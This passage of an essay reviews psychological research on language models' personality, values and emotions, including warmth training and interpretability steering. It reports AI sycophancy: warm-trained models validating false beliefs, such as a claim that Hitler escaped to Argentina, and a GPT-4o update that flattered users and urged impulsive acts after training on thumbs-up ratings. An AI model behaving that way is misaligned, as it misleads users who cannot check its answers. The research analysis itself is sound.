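A high score is therefore good evidence that a model is considerate. Now suppose a developer trains all the models to give agreeable answers to the questionnaire, and the training changes nothing else. If 99 per cent of the considerate models and 99 per cent of the rest then get a high score, half of the high scorers are considerate, the same share as in the whole group, so the score provides no information about how a model treats its users.

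A model can learn the flattering answers to a personality questionnaire, which can make its scores uninformative, just as practice did to the two students' digit-span scores. Reverse-keyed items don't help, because a model can learn the flattering answers to those too.

A test is useful only if training has not directly shaped the model's answers to it. Li and colleagues partly achieve this by training on dialogues rather than questionnaire items, though they still name the trait in the instruction. Huang and colleagues use a second questionnaire, but it covers the same traits in similar words. A behavioural test that shares no wording with the training material would be more convincing. Even that test would lose its value if developers kept adjusting the model until it passed.

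### What warmth training did to accuracy

The clearest evidence that personality training changes behaviour comes from a study of its side effects. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to sound warmer: GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b. The training data consisted of 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations with people, which GPT-4o had rewritten in the style of a caring friend. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to keep all factual details unchanged (the instructions appear in an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, 2025).

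The researchers then asked the original and warm versions questions with verifiable answers, on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4 and 35 per cent wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions made 8.6 percentage points more errors on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. Sometimes the researchers added a personal remark or a false belief to the question, which usually widened the gap:

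| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives a larger range, 10 to 30 points. The average for plain questions is well below that, so the range presumably comes from particular models and harder conditions.

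The Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) reproduces one exchange in which a user asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina and claimed to believe that he did. The original model answered that he did not escape and had died in Berlin. The warm model offered to explore the story with the user and said that declassified documents supported the idea.

Several checks suggest that the warm models had not become worse in general. Their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except that the smallest model dropped 8.6 points on one test. They refused harmful requests about as often as before. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average gap only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The error rates of these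 cold models ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.

A warm prompt had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. In the two models Ibrahim and colleagues tested with such a prompt, it raised errors by up to 12 points in one and 14 in the other when the user stated a false belief. This qualifies Han and colleagues' finding that an agreeable persona hardly affected sycophancy. Their test used moral dilemmas and a different prompt, so a persona may do more harm on factual questions, or when the prompt asks the model to act like a close friend.

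Training for warmth made models less accurate even though the training replies kept their facts. Ibrahim and colleagues hypothesize that this happened because people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting others. A model that has learned this association from human text would become more accommodating when trained to sound warmer. Their definition of warmth may also contribute, since the rewriting instructions asked for reassurance and validation of the user's feelings. A model could easily extend that validation to the user's beliefs. The study therefore doesn't show that every kind of warmth reduces accuracy. Training that included many examples of kind but firm disagreement might avoid the problem, and Ibrahim and colleagues accept that commercial developers may have methods that better balance warmth and accuracy.

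### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI had run into a similar problem a year before that study appeared in *Nature*. On 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wanted to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive and effective. The updated model was so flattering that OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

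In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that, besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. It also mentioned the risks of emotional over-reliance and harm to mental health.

OpenAI said it had relied too much on users' immediate reactions. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that the training gave too much weight to "thumbs up" ratings. This is another case of a score becoming a target. A thumbs up is some evidence that an answer was helpful, but people also like being told that they are right, so a model trained to earn thumbs up can get more of them through flattery. The ratings are also a poor guide to the personality users want in the long run, since many users complained about the one the ratings had helped produce.

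The episode is weaker evidence than the experiment, because it rests on a company's account of its own product and had no controlled comparison. But it shows that the problem can occur in a leading commercial chatbot as well as in models that academics have trained on a few thousand replies.

### Why agreeableness can be a fault in an assistant

Agreeableness, which in people combines compassion, politeness and trust, can do more harm in an assistant than in a friend. Most of us want agreeable friends, but friends also have their own opinions and know something about our lives, and we can discount the praise of one who likes everything. People often consult an assistant because they can't judge the answer themselves. If it agrees with a patient's mistaken idea about a drug, the patient may have no way of noticing. The same model may also be talking to millions of people, so if it tends to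 give in, it can repeat the error far more often than any one person could.

Respondents to the BFI-2 score lower on agreeableness if they say they find fault with others or are suspicious of their intentions. But an assistant that reviews a contract should find fault with it, and one that screens emails for fraud should be suspicious. Training a model to maximize its agreeableness score would work against these abilities. Aiming for compassion and courtesy without deference would make more sense, but a developer can't tell from a single agreeableness score whether a model has that combination.

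Developers now publish descriptions of the character they want, which are more specific than a Big Five profile. Anthropic's constitution lists qualities such as curiosity, warmth and directness, and OpenAI's Model Spec instructs models not to be sycophantic. These documents use everyday words for personality but little of the psychology built on them. They don't set a level of warmth on any scale or name a population to compare the model with, so nobody can use them to calculate whether a model is warm enough.

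They do describe how the model should act in particular situations, and evaluators can test directly whether it acts that way. To check the rule against sycophancy, for example, they can ask the same factual questions with and without stating a user's false belief, as Ibrahim and colleagues did, and count how many more answers the model gets wrong when the belief is stated.

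## Can psychology tell us what values an AI has, or should have?

Psychology can help researchers measure the values that a model expresses, although the results depend heavily on how they ask. But a survey of human values can't settle which values a model should have. If 70 per cent of people put security above freedom, a developer knows which choice most users would accept, but majorities can be wrong, as they were in many societies about slavery. People also answer such surveys about their own lives, and someone who values excitement may not want an assistant that takes risks with her pension.

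### What the circle of values predicts

Schwartz placed his ten basic values in a circle because acting on one can help or hinder acting on another. A woman who leaves a safe job to sail round the world, for example, gives up some security to pursue stimulation. *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the ten values fall into four groups. Openness to change lies opposite conservation, which includes security and tradition. Self-enhancement, which includes power, lies opposite self-transcendence, which includes universalism.

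The theory predicts how values correlate across people. In an idealised version with the ten values evenly spaced around a circle, the correlation between two values is the cosine of the angle between them. Neighbouring values, which are 36 degrees apart, would correlate at 0.81, values a quarter of a circle apart at 0, and opposite values at −1. Real correlations are much weaker but should follow the same order. A single model's high rating for kindness is therefore not evidence of this structure. To test for it, researchers need to simulate many respondents and check whether those that rate power higher tend to rate universalism lower.

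Researchers subtract each respondent's average rating from their scores, which produces some negative correlations whatever the respondents are like. As with Krakauer's benchmarks, the subtraction forces the average correlation below zero, to about −0.11 if the ten values vary equally. Evidence for the theory therefore has to come from which pairs of values are negatively correlated.

In *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (2024), Naama Rozen and four co-authors tested whether language models' answers show the circular structure found in human values. They gave six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, a 57-item questionnaire that covers the 19 values of Schwartz's refined theory. Each model took it 300 times in total, under five prompts. The circle can appear, but only under certain prompts, according to the summary in *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026). As with personality,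 a model could reproduce the human pattern just because it learned it from text, so the pattern wouldn't show that the model itself gives up one value for another when they conflict.

*Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) builds conflict between values into its answer format. People and models sort the same 140 statements by importance in a Q-sort. Each level of importance has a limited number of places, so nobody can rate everything highly. The researchers then compare the models' sorting with a human reference structure. Didenko and colleagues say the human study's 35 participants are too few to represent humanity.

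### Three kinds of evidence

Researchers can use questionnaires to ask models about their values directly. *Value Portrait* (2025) tries to improve the questionnaire items by checking that people's answers correlate with established questionnaires, but this shows only what the answers mean when people give them. Ye and colleagues report that the values models express on questionnaires often differ from those they express in open-ended conversation. In one study that Didenko and colleagues describe, the median rank correlation between a model's answers to a Schwartz questionnaire and its free-text responses to situations was only 0.04.

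Didenko and colleagues therefore built their own benchmark, GYROval, from scenarios. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) and *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) provide the other two kinds of evidence. The first asked models to choose between outcomes, and the second studied real conversations with Anthropic's Claude.

| | Didenko and colleagues | Mazeika and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
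|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 224 scenarios | 500 outcomes, compared in pairs | 308,210 conversations |
| Models | 20 | 23 | Claude 3 and 3.5 models |
| What the model does | Picks one of two legitimate actions | Picks the outcome it prefers | Answers a user |
| What the researchers calculate | Share of choices on one side of a value dimension | A utility for each outcome | How often each of 3,307 values appears |

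### Stable rankings and shifting scores

GYROval uses two dimensions based on the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey. One runs from sacred to secular values and the other from obedience to emancipation, which includes autonomy and equality. The scenarios combine seven themes, such as family and work, with four roles for the model: giving advice, acting as an agent, choosing on someone's behalf or judging another person's behaviour.

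The models chose the secular or emancipative option in 80 per cent of cases when judging others, but in only 57 per cent when acting as agents. The two roles used different scenarios, so some of this gap may come from the scenarios' content. Either way, a score from one kind of scenario is a poor guide to a model's values in general.

Didenko and colleagues argue that the ranking of models is more dependable than their scores. They ranked the models within each role, theme, language (English and Russian) and temperature setting, and measured the agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings match. W averages 0.5 for two random rankings and 0.25 for four, so they compared each result with thousands of random shuffles. Agreement was above chance in every case. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in all four roles on both dimensions. But the middle of the ranking was unstable.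 On the emancipation dimension, the model T-lite ranged from 4th to 19th place depending on the role.

Response bias could also make the rankings look stable. Among the 141 items where an automatic check could identify the secular or emancipative option, it was the second option 91.5 per cent of the time, and the order never changed in the main study. Suppose two models are evenly split on the content, but one of them simply picks the second option in a fifth of scenarios. If the 91.5 per cent holds throughout, that model scores

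0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.915 = 0.58

while the other scores 0.50. The difference would persist across roles, languages and temperatures. A pilot study found no substantial effect of order, but its records omit the number of items and the models used. Didenko and colleagues plan to repeat part of the study with the options swapped.

### Fitting a utility function

Mazeika and colleagues offered models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They asked about each chosen pair 20 times, ten in each order. They then gave every outcome x an average utility μ and a variance σ², chosen so that the following formula matched the models' choices as closely as possible:

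P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here Φ converts a distance into a probability using the normal curve. If x has an average utility of 1.0, y has 0.2 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 79 per cent of the time.

A good fit means a single ranking of outcomes can predict the model's choices. In the conference version of the paper, Mazeika and colleagues report that fitted utilities predicted GPT-4o's preferences on unseen pairs with 92.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 50.3 per cent for random answers. Bigger models were more coherent. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x.

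The most disturbing results concern the value of human lives. Mazeika and colleagues estimated how much utility a model assigns to saving N people from a given country:

utility = a × ln(N) + b

From this they calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. In their formula, a reflects how much the model's choices depend on the number of people saved, and b reflects how much it favours a country regardless of that number. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is e raised to the power of (difference in b) / a. If the difference in b is 0.46, the rate is about 1.6 lives to one when a is 1, but about 10 to one when a is 0.2. A high exchange rate can therefore mean that a model strongly favours one country, or that its choices barely depend on how many people it saves. Either would be a serious fault in a system that allocates medical aid.

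### Values in real conversations

Huang and colleagues took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 44 per cent that called for judgement rather than mainly facts. A Claude model then labelled the values in each answer. For example, if a user complained about a job that didn't suit them and the assistant suggested reshaping it, the label might be "personal agency". Human reviewers agreed with the labels in 98.8 per cent of the cases they checked.

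The most common values were helpfulness (23.4 per cent of conversations), professionalism (22.9), transparency (17.4), clarity (16.6) and thoroughness (14.3). Many others depended on the topic, such as "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice. All of Schwartz's values had some equivalent in the data. But practical and epistemic values, such as logical coherence, made up more than half of the values expressed, and most frameworks for human values barely cover epistemic ones. A Schwartz questionnaire would therefore miss many of the values Claude expresses at work.

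Because these are real conversations, there is no artificial test for the model to recognise. But users choose the topics, so how often a value appears depends on their requests as well as the model's values. Frequency is also a poor measure of which values the model puts first. A waiter is helpful at every table, but we learn more about his values when a customer asks him to lie about an allergen. The comparable cases are the 3.0 per cent of conversations in which Claude strongly resisted the user, typically when a request was likely to break Anthropic's rules. In those conversations, it expressed values related to preventing harm.

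Huang and colleagues also describe Claude's values as much more concentrated than those of its users. The comparison is uneven because they counted values that Claude's answers implied, but to protect users' privacy they counted only the values that users stated outright.

### When the question creates the preference

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested how far a model's apparent cultural values depend on the form of the question. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for a number instead of the full answer, often changed the results by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. That benchmark is quite low, because one step on the four-point answer scale is 0.33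 and national averages vary less than individuals do. Still, a finding that a model is "closer to Germany than to Japan" could easily change if the options were reversed.

They also asked the models to compare cover letters that differed in cultural style, such as individualist or collectivist. Making the models explain their reasoning first significantly changed their preferences on three of six cultural dimensions.

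In their most striking test, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the value of lives across the same 11 countries that Mazeika and colleagues had used. When GPT-4o had to favour one country in each pair, its choices produced a hierarchy. When the researchers added "No preference" to the scale, GPT-4o chose that option every time, so all the countries scored exactly 0.50.

Suppose a model has no preference between countries but, when forced to choose, names the one that comes first in the alphabet. It chooses China over Pakistan and Pakistan over the United States. These choices contain no cycles, and a utility function fits them perfectly, yet the model would choose "No preference" if it could. We therefore can't tell from coherence alone whether a model's choices reflect its values or just a consistent way of breaking ties.

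Mazeika and colleagues had already answered part of this objection. Models sometimes pick "A" whichever outcome it stands for, which they interpret as expressing indifference. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and this made the fitted utilities more accurate. They also found that GPT-4o's utilities hardly changed with the language, wording or labels of the options. But swapping the order doesn't affect an alphabetical rule, and none of the other changes allowed the model to decline to choose.

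The experiment by Khan and colleagues doesn't fully explain the exchange rates either. A model that valued all lives equally and only broke ties would still save ten Americans rather than one Japanese person. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings of countries rather than estimating exchange rates, so a better test would offer "No preference" when the numbers of lives differ. In an online discussion, Mantas Mazeika said that letting models reason before they answer brings the exchange rates much closer to 1, so the large differences may appear mostly when models answer without reasoning first.

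A neutral answer may not be an honest one. Post-training may have taught GPT-4o to say that all lives are equal, even if it favors some when it has to choose. Researchers who want to know what a model endorses should allow neutral answers, but a hospital that plans to use the model to ration care needs to know how it chooses between patients when it can't stay neutral.

### Do the measured preferences guide decisions?

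In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared what 24 models say they value with what they choose in concrete dilemmas. The 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, came from AI developers' published principles. When the models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to direct questions about values, they did so between 48.2 and 100 per cent of the time. Leaving out these answers made the remaining preferences better predictors of forced choices in the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to near zero or below for many models, because too few definite choices remained for a reliable ranking.

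When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option over 60 per cent of the time. But naming an option is close to stating a preference. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether models do better work when an outcome with a high fitted utility is at stake. Judges compared 8,400 pairs of work without knowing which outcome was at stake in each, and the main analysis found no clear difference in quality, even though the outcomes differed substantially in utility. The utilities may not motivate the models, or the models may already do their best on every task.

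### Which humans?

Even if we could measure a model's values perfectly, we would still have to decide whose values it should have. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues that AI researchers have neglected this question in favour of technical ones. He doubts that the alignment problem can be solved even in principle, because individuals, companies and nations have deeply conflicting interests. He also worries that people who work on alignment pay too little attention to countries such as China, where Western models of politics don't apply well.

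The conflicts are real, but I think they support a narrower conclusion than Miller's. People who disagree about religion still use the same hospitals and follow the same traffic laws, and nearly all of them would want an assistant to refuse to help a poisoner. His question is hardest where reasonable people want opposite things, for example when a teenager asks for help leaving her parents' religion.

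One response is to let a representative group decide. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to reproduce how a simulated citizens' assembly split its votes on each question. On questions left out of the training, the model's agreement with the majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. But the assembly doesn't resolve the point Miller raised, because the researchers chose the country and the range of politics before anyone voted. For each question, another language model played six characters based on American census profiles, each either a Democrat or a Republican.

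A real assembly might not produce a consistent set of values either. Suppose three equally large groups rank honesty, kindness and loyalty as follows:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Honesty | Kindness | Loyalty |
| 2 | Kindness | Loyalty | Honesty |
| 3 | Loyalty | Honesty | Kindness |

Suppose two thirds of people put honesty above kindness, two thirds put kindness above loyalty, and two thirds put loyalty above honesty. Each person's ranking can be consistent even though the majority's preferences form a cycle. The survey data don't determine how to resolve the cycle, so somebody has to choose a rule.

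Another response is to give each culture a model that reflects its own values. Khan and colleagues tried this by prompting models to answer as people from particular countries. With a standard prompt, the average gap between the models' answers and the human answers was about six times the gap between different countries' human answers. An optimised prompt reduced this to about twice the gap between countries. Alignment training may also make such variety harder to achieve, since Ye and colleagues report that it makes the values models express more uniform.

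Matching a model to a culture also assumes that surveys measure the same values everywhere, a property called measurement invariance. Researchers disagree about how strictly it must hold, and Didenko and colleagues summarise the dispute. The political scientist Christian Welzel and several colleagues argue that strict invariance is too demanding a standard. Bart Meuleman and colleagues reply that violating it distorts conclusions. Half of GYROval is based on an index of emancipative values that Welzel created, and Sokolov found that this index is not invariant across countries or cultural zones. Only the part about personal choices, such as divorce and abortion, was comparable across countries.

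Both sides have a point, because they use surveys for different purposes. An index can help predict which countries will become more democratic even if some of its questions work differently in different places. But if Swedes and Pakistanis interpret a question about obedience differently, the gap between their average answers partly reflects that difference in interpretation. A claim that a model's values are closer to Sweden's than to Pakistan's depends on such gaps, so the questions would have to work the same way for Swedes, Pakistanis and the model.

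## What would it mean to give an AI emotions or emotional intelligence?

An "emotional" AI could mean any of four things. It could recognise emotion, as a call-centre program does when it detects anger in a caller's voice. It could express emotion, as a chatbot does when it writes "I'm so sorry, that sounds awful". It could have internal states that serve some of the functions of emotion, such as a state that makes a robot abandon its current task when it detects smoke, as fear might in a person. Or it could actually feel emotion. People can have one of these without another, as when an actor expresses grief without feeling it, so evidence that an AI has one is not automatically evidence that it has the others.

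| What the designer wants | What it means | What could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Working out what someone feels, and why | Ability tests with right and wrong answers |
| Expression | Producing words or a tone that convey an emotion | Ratings of the system's output |
| Control | Having states that change priorities, as fear does in people | Experiments that alter the state and observe the system's choices |
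| Feeling | Having an experience of the emotion | No existing psychological test |

Ability tests of emotional intelligence also cover what to do about an emotion. *The Emotional Intelligence of the GPT-4 Large Language Model* distinguishes two ways an AI can acquire such skills. Developers can train a narrow system for one task, such as labelling faces, or the skills can emerge in a general language model that nobody trained specifically for them.

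### Six models take five tests

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) examined what emotional intelligence had emerged in ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. They used five multiple-choice tests made up of short written scenes. In one item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker must choose whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness.

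Each model took each test ten times, in separate conversations. The researchers compared the results with the human averages from the studies that first validated the tests. They later gave the same tests, two of them in shortened form, to new samples of 90 to 97 people online. The last column shows the score expected from random guessing.

| Test | What it asks | Models | Original human sample | Later human sample | Guessing |
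|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | What does this person feel? | 78% | 60% | 63% | 20% |
| GEMOK-Blends | Which two emotions does this person feel? | 85% | 67% | 68% | 20% |
| STEM | What should this person do about a bad situation? | 78% | 52% | 69% | 25% |
| GECo Regulation | What would you think if this upset you at work? | 86% | 56% | 54% | 50% |
| GECo Management | What would you do about someone else's emotion? | 75% | 45% | 54% | 20% |

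The models averaged 81 per cent. The original human samples averaged 56 per cent and the later ones 62 per cent, which reduces the models' lead from 25 points to 19. Much of the change comes from the STEM, whose original sample was Australian undergraduates. The later participants averaged 39 years old and took the short form, so experience or easier items could explain their better scores.

The study calculates statistical significance as if the 60 runs were 60 respondents, although only six models took part. The main result doesn't depend on those calculations, because even the weakest model on each test beat both human averages. All six models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to how today's systems compare with one another.

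### Who decides the right answer?

The test-makers relied on experts for the STEM's correct answers and on appraisal theory for the STEU's. Appraisal theory holds that an emotion depends on how a person evaluates an event. Relief, for example, follows when something unpleasant stops. The GEMOK-Blends answers come from theory and research about which thoughts, bodily changes and expressions go with each emotion. A high score therefore shows that a model's answers agree with experts and theories that its training data probably covered at length.

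The GECo Regulation test gives one point for choosing two healthy ways of thinking about a problem, half a point for choosing one healthy and one unhealthy, and none for choosing two unhealthy ones. There are two of each, so they form six possible pairs, and random guessing scores

(1 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 6 = 0.5

People scored only slightly higher, at 56 and 54 per cent. But the test asks what they *would* think, and someone who knows that brooding is unhealthy may honestly answer that they would brood, so their score reflects habits as well as knowledge. A model that picks the healthy thoughts has shown only that it can identify them. The models' lead over the original samples was largest, at 30 points, on the two GECo tests, which both ask what the test-taker would think or do.

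The models may also have already seen some of the items, since the STEM, STEU and GEMOK-Blends items are available online. This probably doesn't fully explain their scores, because they did just as well on the GECo Regulation items, which are restricted by copyright.

Across 105 items, the share of people who answered correctly correlated at 0.46 with the share of correct answers from the models. Schlegel and colleagues suggest that people and models may use the cues in the text in similar ways. The correlation could also arise because some of the official answers are debatable, which would lower both groups' scores on those items. For example, one GEMOK-Blends item describes a woman enjoying a concert and includes both "happiness and pleasure" and "joy and happiness" as options, and a perceptive person could easily choose the one marked wrong.

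### Tests written by ChatGPT

Schlegel and colleagues then had ChatGPT-4 write a new version of every test, including the answers. To check that it had not just paraphrased the originals, they asked 434 people to rate how similar the old and new scenes were. The raters found no close match for 88 per cent of the 105 new scenes. Another 467 people took both versions of one test.

Average scores on the two versions were practically the same, at 62 and 63 per cent, but only because large differences on individual tests cancelled out. ChatGPT's version of the short STEM was much too easy, with people scoring 93 per cent compared with 69 per cent on the original. Its version of GEMOK-Blends was considerably harder than the original, and scores fell from 68 to 47 per cent.

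Scores on the old and new versions were moderately correlated, at 0.46 on average. The new STEU items had very low internal consistency, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.11, but the original short form's alpha was also low, at 0.41. Four of the five original tests had an alpha below 0.6, which makes them poor instruments for assessing individuals.

Writing a scene with a defensible answer takes more than choosing an answer from a list. But ChatGPT-4 had plenty of examples to follow, because it had just worked through the original items in the same conversation and the researchers had corrected its mistakes. They conclude that it can produce a useful first draft, which test-makers still have to try out on people.

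### Why a conversation is harder than a vignette

A vignette gives the test-taker most of the relevant information. In one GECo item, a colleague has lost his job, he is crying and very sad, and you have a meeting in ten minutes. The item then lists five things you could do. A chatbot's user, however, may write only "guess who has his Fridays free now". The model has to recognize that something is wrong, work out what it is, write a response without a list of options, and then handle the user's reply, which may be a joke.

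Longer conversations also give a model more chances to make mistakes. If it responded well 81 per cent of the time and each turn were independent, it would get through ten turns without a mistake in only 12 per cent of conversations (0.81¹⁰). Real turns aren't independent, and a good listener can repair a clumsy remark, but no vignette test measures whether a model can do this. Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge that real situations are often ambiguous and that most studies use single prompts rather than long conversations. They also note that the tests come from Australia and Switzerland, so an answer scored as correct may be inappropriate elsewhere.

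They nevertheless expect models to be more consistent than people, who get tired or moody and don't always do what they know is best. But Ibrahim and colleagues found that models trained to be warm made extra factual errors, especially when the user expressed sadness, which makes this advantage doubtful. Such errors wouldn't necessarily lower a model's score on a vignette test, where the user never pushes back and the model never has to choose between comforting someone and correcting them.

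Schlegel and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT's answers to patients' questions on an online forum were rated more empathetic than doctors' answers. The questions were real, but the study compared only single written replies. A stronger test would have people discuss a problem they currently have at length with either a model or a trained listener, then check weeks later how they were doing, because a flattering conversation can be very satisfying at the time.

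### Emotion as an interruption

Skill with other people's emotions doesn't require having any of one's own. The classic argument for building something like emotion into a machine comes from Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI. Simon wrote *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967) in reply to the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had complained that computer models of thought had no emotions and usually pursued a single goal.

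Simon assumed that the mind does roughly one thing at a time, breaking each goal into smaller ones. For example, to reach the 1400 block, a person walks one block, crosses an intersection and repeats. The mind stops working on a goal when it succeeds, does well enough, runs out of time or has tried everything it knows. It keeps other goals in a queue.

This works in a calm environment, but a pedestrian must respond to an approaching lorry immediately rather than put it in the queue. A mind therefore also needs an interrupt system that watches for urgent needs during the main task and can set that task aside, either for good or until the danger has passed. Simon identified this mechanism with emotion. He listed three sources of interruption: events in the environment, such as a loud noise; bodily needs, such as hunger; and associations in memory, such as a thought that provokes anxiety.

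For bodily needs, he proposed that pressure builds up over time and interrupts at a threshold. Suppose thirst rises by 10 points an hour and hunger by 3, and each interrupts at 60. Thirst will interrupt after 6 hours and hunger after 20. Thirst should rise faster because the body can go longer without food than without water.

The theory also explains why emotion fades with practice. A novice cyclist keeps breaking off a conversation to look at the road, but an experienced one has learned to balance and talk at once, so is interrupted less often. Other people remain among the most unpredictable parts of our environment, which in Simon's view is why social life is so emotional.

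Simon's definition seems to describe one function of emotion, interruption, rather than emotion itself. One of his own examples is EPAM, a program that simulated how people memorise nonsense syllables. It could break off learning one syllable when the next appeared, but hardly anyone would say that the program was startled. Simon conceded that his theory probably doesn't cover the intense emotion that music can produce, since music need not interrupt anything.

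### What a machine would need

A designer can build Simon's mechanism without settling what emotion is. An AI agent might be moving a company's files to a new server when an employee writes that the payroll program needs those files in ten minutes. If the agent reads messages only after finishing, it will read this one too late. It needs to check for messages between steps, which fits Simon's account because he allowed a single processor to keep watch by switching rapidly between tasks. It also needs a way to compare the urgency of payroll with that of the move, and a record of which files it has already moved so that it can resume.

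Setting the threshold is difficult, because one that is too high leaves the employees unpaid, while one that is too low lets every message stop the work, so the files never arrive. Simon described the same problem in people, whose behaviour becomes disorganised when an alarm keeps interrupting their response to it. The threshold should also change with experience, so that the agent learns which warnings it can ignore.

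Giving a language model a description of its emotions doesn't achieve this. *An appraisal-based chain-of-emotion architecture for affective language model game agents* describes video game characters that appraise a situation before responding to it. When the researchers tested the idea on STEU items with GPT-3.5, performance depended on the prompting strategy. Such an appraisal can help a character react believably to an insult, but to serve the function Simon had in mind, it would also have to be able to stop whatever the character was doing.

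### Emotion concepts inside language models

Language models might have acquired something like emotional states without anyone designing them. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (Anthropic, 2026) gives two reasons to expect this. Training pushes models to act like characters with human traits, and models are known to form internal representations of abstract concepts that influence their behavior. A model might therefore develop machinery that "emulates aspects of human psychology, like emotions". This hypothesis is about what controls a model's behavior, and it could be true whether or not the model feels anything.

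Finding a representation of an emotion in a model isn't enough to show that the model has that emotion. A novelist needs a concept of jealousy to write a jealous character but needn't be jealous. Likewise, a model that predicts text has to keep track of what the people in the text feel. To show that an emotion concept also affects the model's own conduct, researchers have to strengthen or weaken the concept and see whether that conduct changes.

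*AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) shows how such an intervention works in two small models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which re-describes a model's activations as thousands of separate features. From these features they built a steering vector for each emotion and used it much like a persona vector. They had the models write sentences from a cue word, such as "conduct", and compared how the sentences' emotions were classified with and without steering. They also asked Gemma questions with one emotional theme while steering its answers towards another emotion.

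These comparisons measure the emotion in the text, so they test how a model expresses emotion. A vector that makes a model write fearful sentences might not affect whether it takes a risk. To show that the vector also controls behavior, researchers need to measure the model's choices as well as its wording.

Stanford University's Luo Lab says Anthropic's experiments suggest that "a kind of psychiatric monitoring and intervention" can be useful for language models. For example, a developer might raise an alarm if a representation of frustration became strong while a model was writing code. This would be worth doing if the signal predicted bad decisions earlier or more reliably than the model's output did. The lab considers it debatable whether a language model's emotional computations can teach us about those in a brain.

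### Can a chatbot become anxious?

Psychologists have long distinguished passing emotions from lasting dispositions. *Impact of COVID-19 on Mental Health of Chinese Residents in Its Initial Stage* describes the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, which has 20 items about how anxious respondents feel now and 20 about how anxious they generally feel. Respondents rate each item from 1 to 4, so scores on each half range from 20 to 80.

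In 2025, Ziv Ben-Zion and colleagues had GPT-4 read accounts of traumatic events before answering anxiety questions about the present moment. Its reported anxiety rose. Adding relaxation exercises to the prompt then lowered it, though not to its original level.

Response bias alone can't explain the rise. Half of these items are reverse-keyed, so a model that gave every item the same answer would always score 50 (classified as moderate anxiety in the study of Chinese residents). GPT-4 must have responded to what the items meant.

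There are still two ways to read the result. The traumatic text may have put the model into a state that works like anxiety and would affect other things it does. Or the model may simply have continued the text in the same tone, since "I feel tense" follows more naturally from a description of a car crash than "I feel calm" does. All text changes a model's activations, so a change inside the model isn't enough to decide between them. The difference lies in how far the effects spread:

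| Experiment | Prediction if a state like anxiety has developed | Prediction if the model only continues the tone |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the distressing text with an unrelated card game | More cautious play | Ordinary play |
| Strengthen an internal fear vector, with only neutral text in the prompt | Anxious answers and more cautious play | Anxious answers, ordinary play |
| Weaken that vector, with the distressing text still in the prompt | Calmer answers and bolder play | Calmer answers, no change in play |

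The card game needs a careful control because Kocielnik and colleagues found that even an ordinary personality questionnaire made models play more boldly. Researchers could use an equally long and gloomy text that contains no danger, such as a bitter complaint about a wet holiday. The experiment with neutral text is more informative because the model has no gloomy tone to continue.

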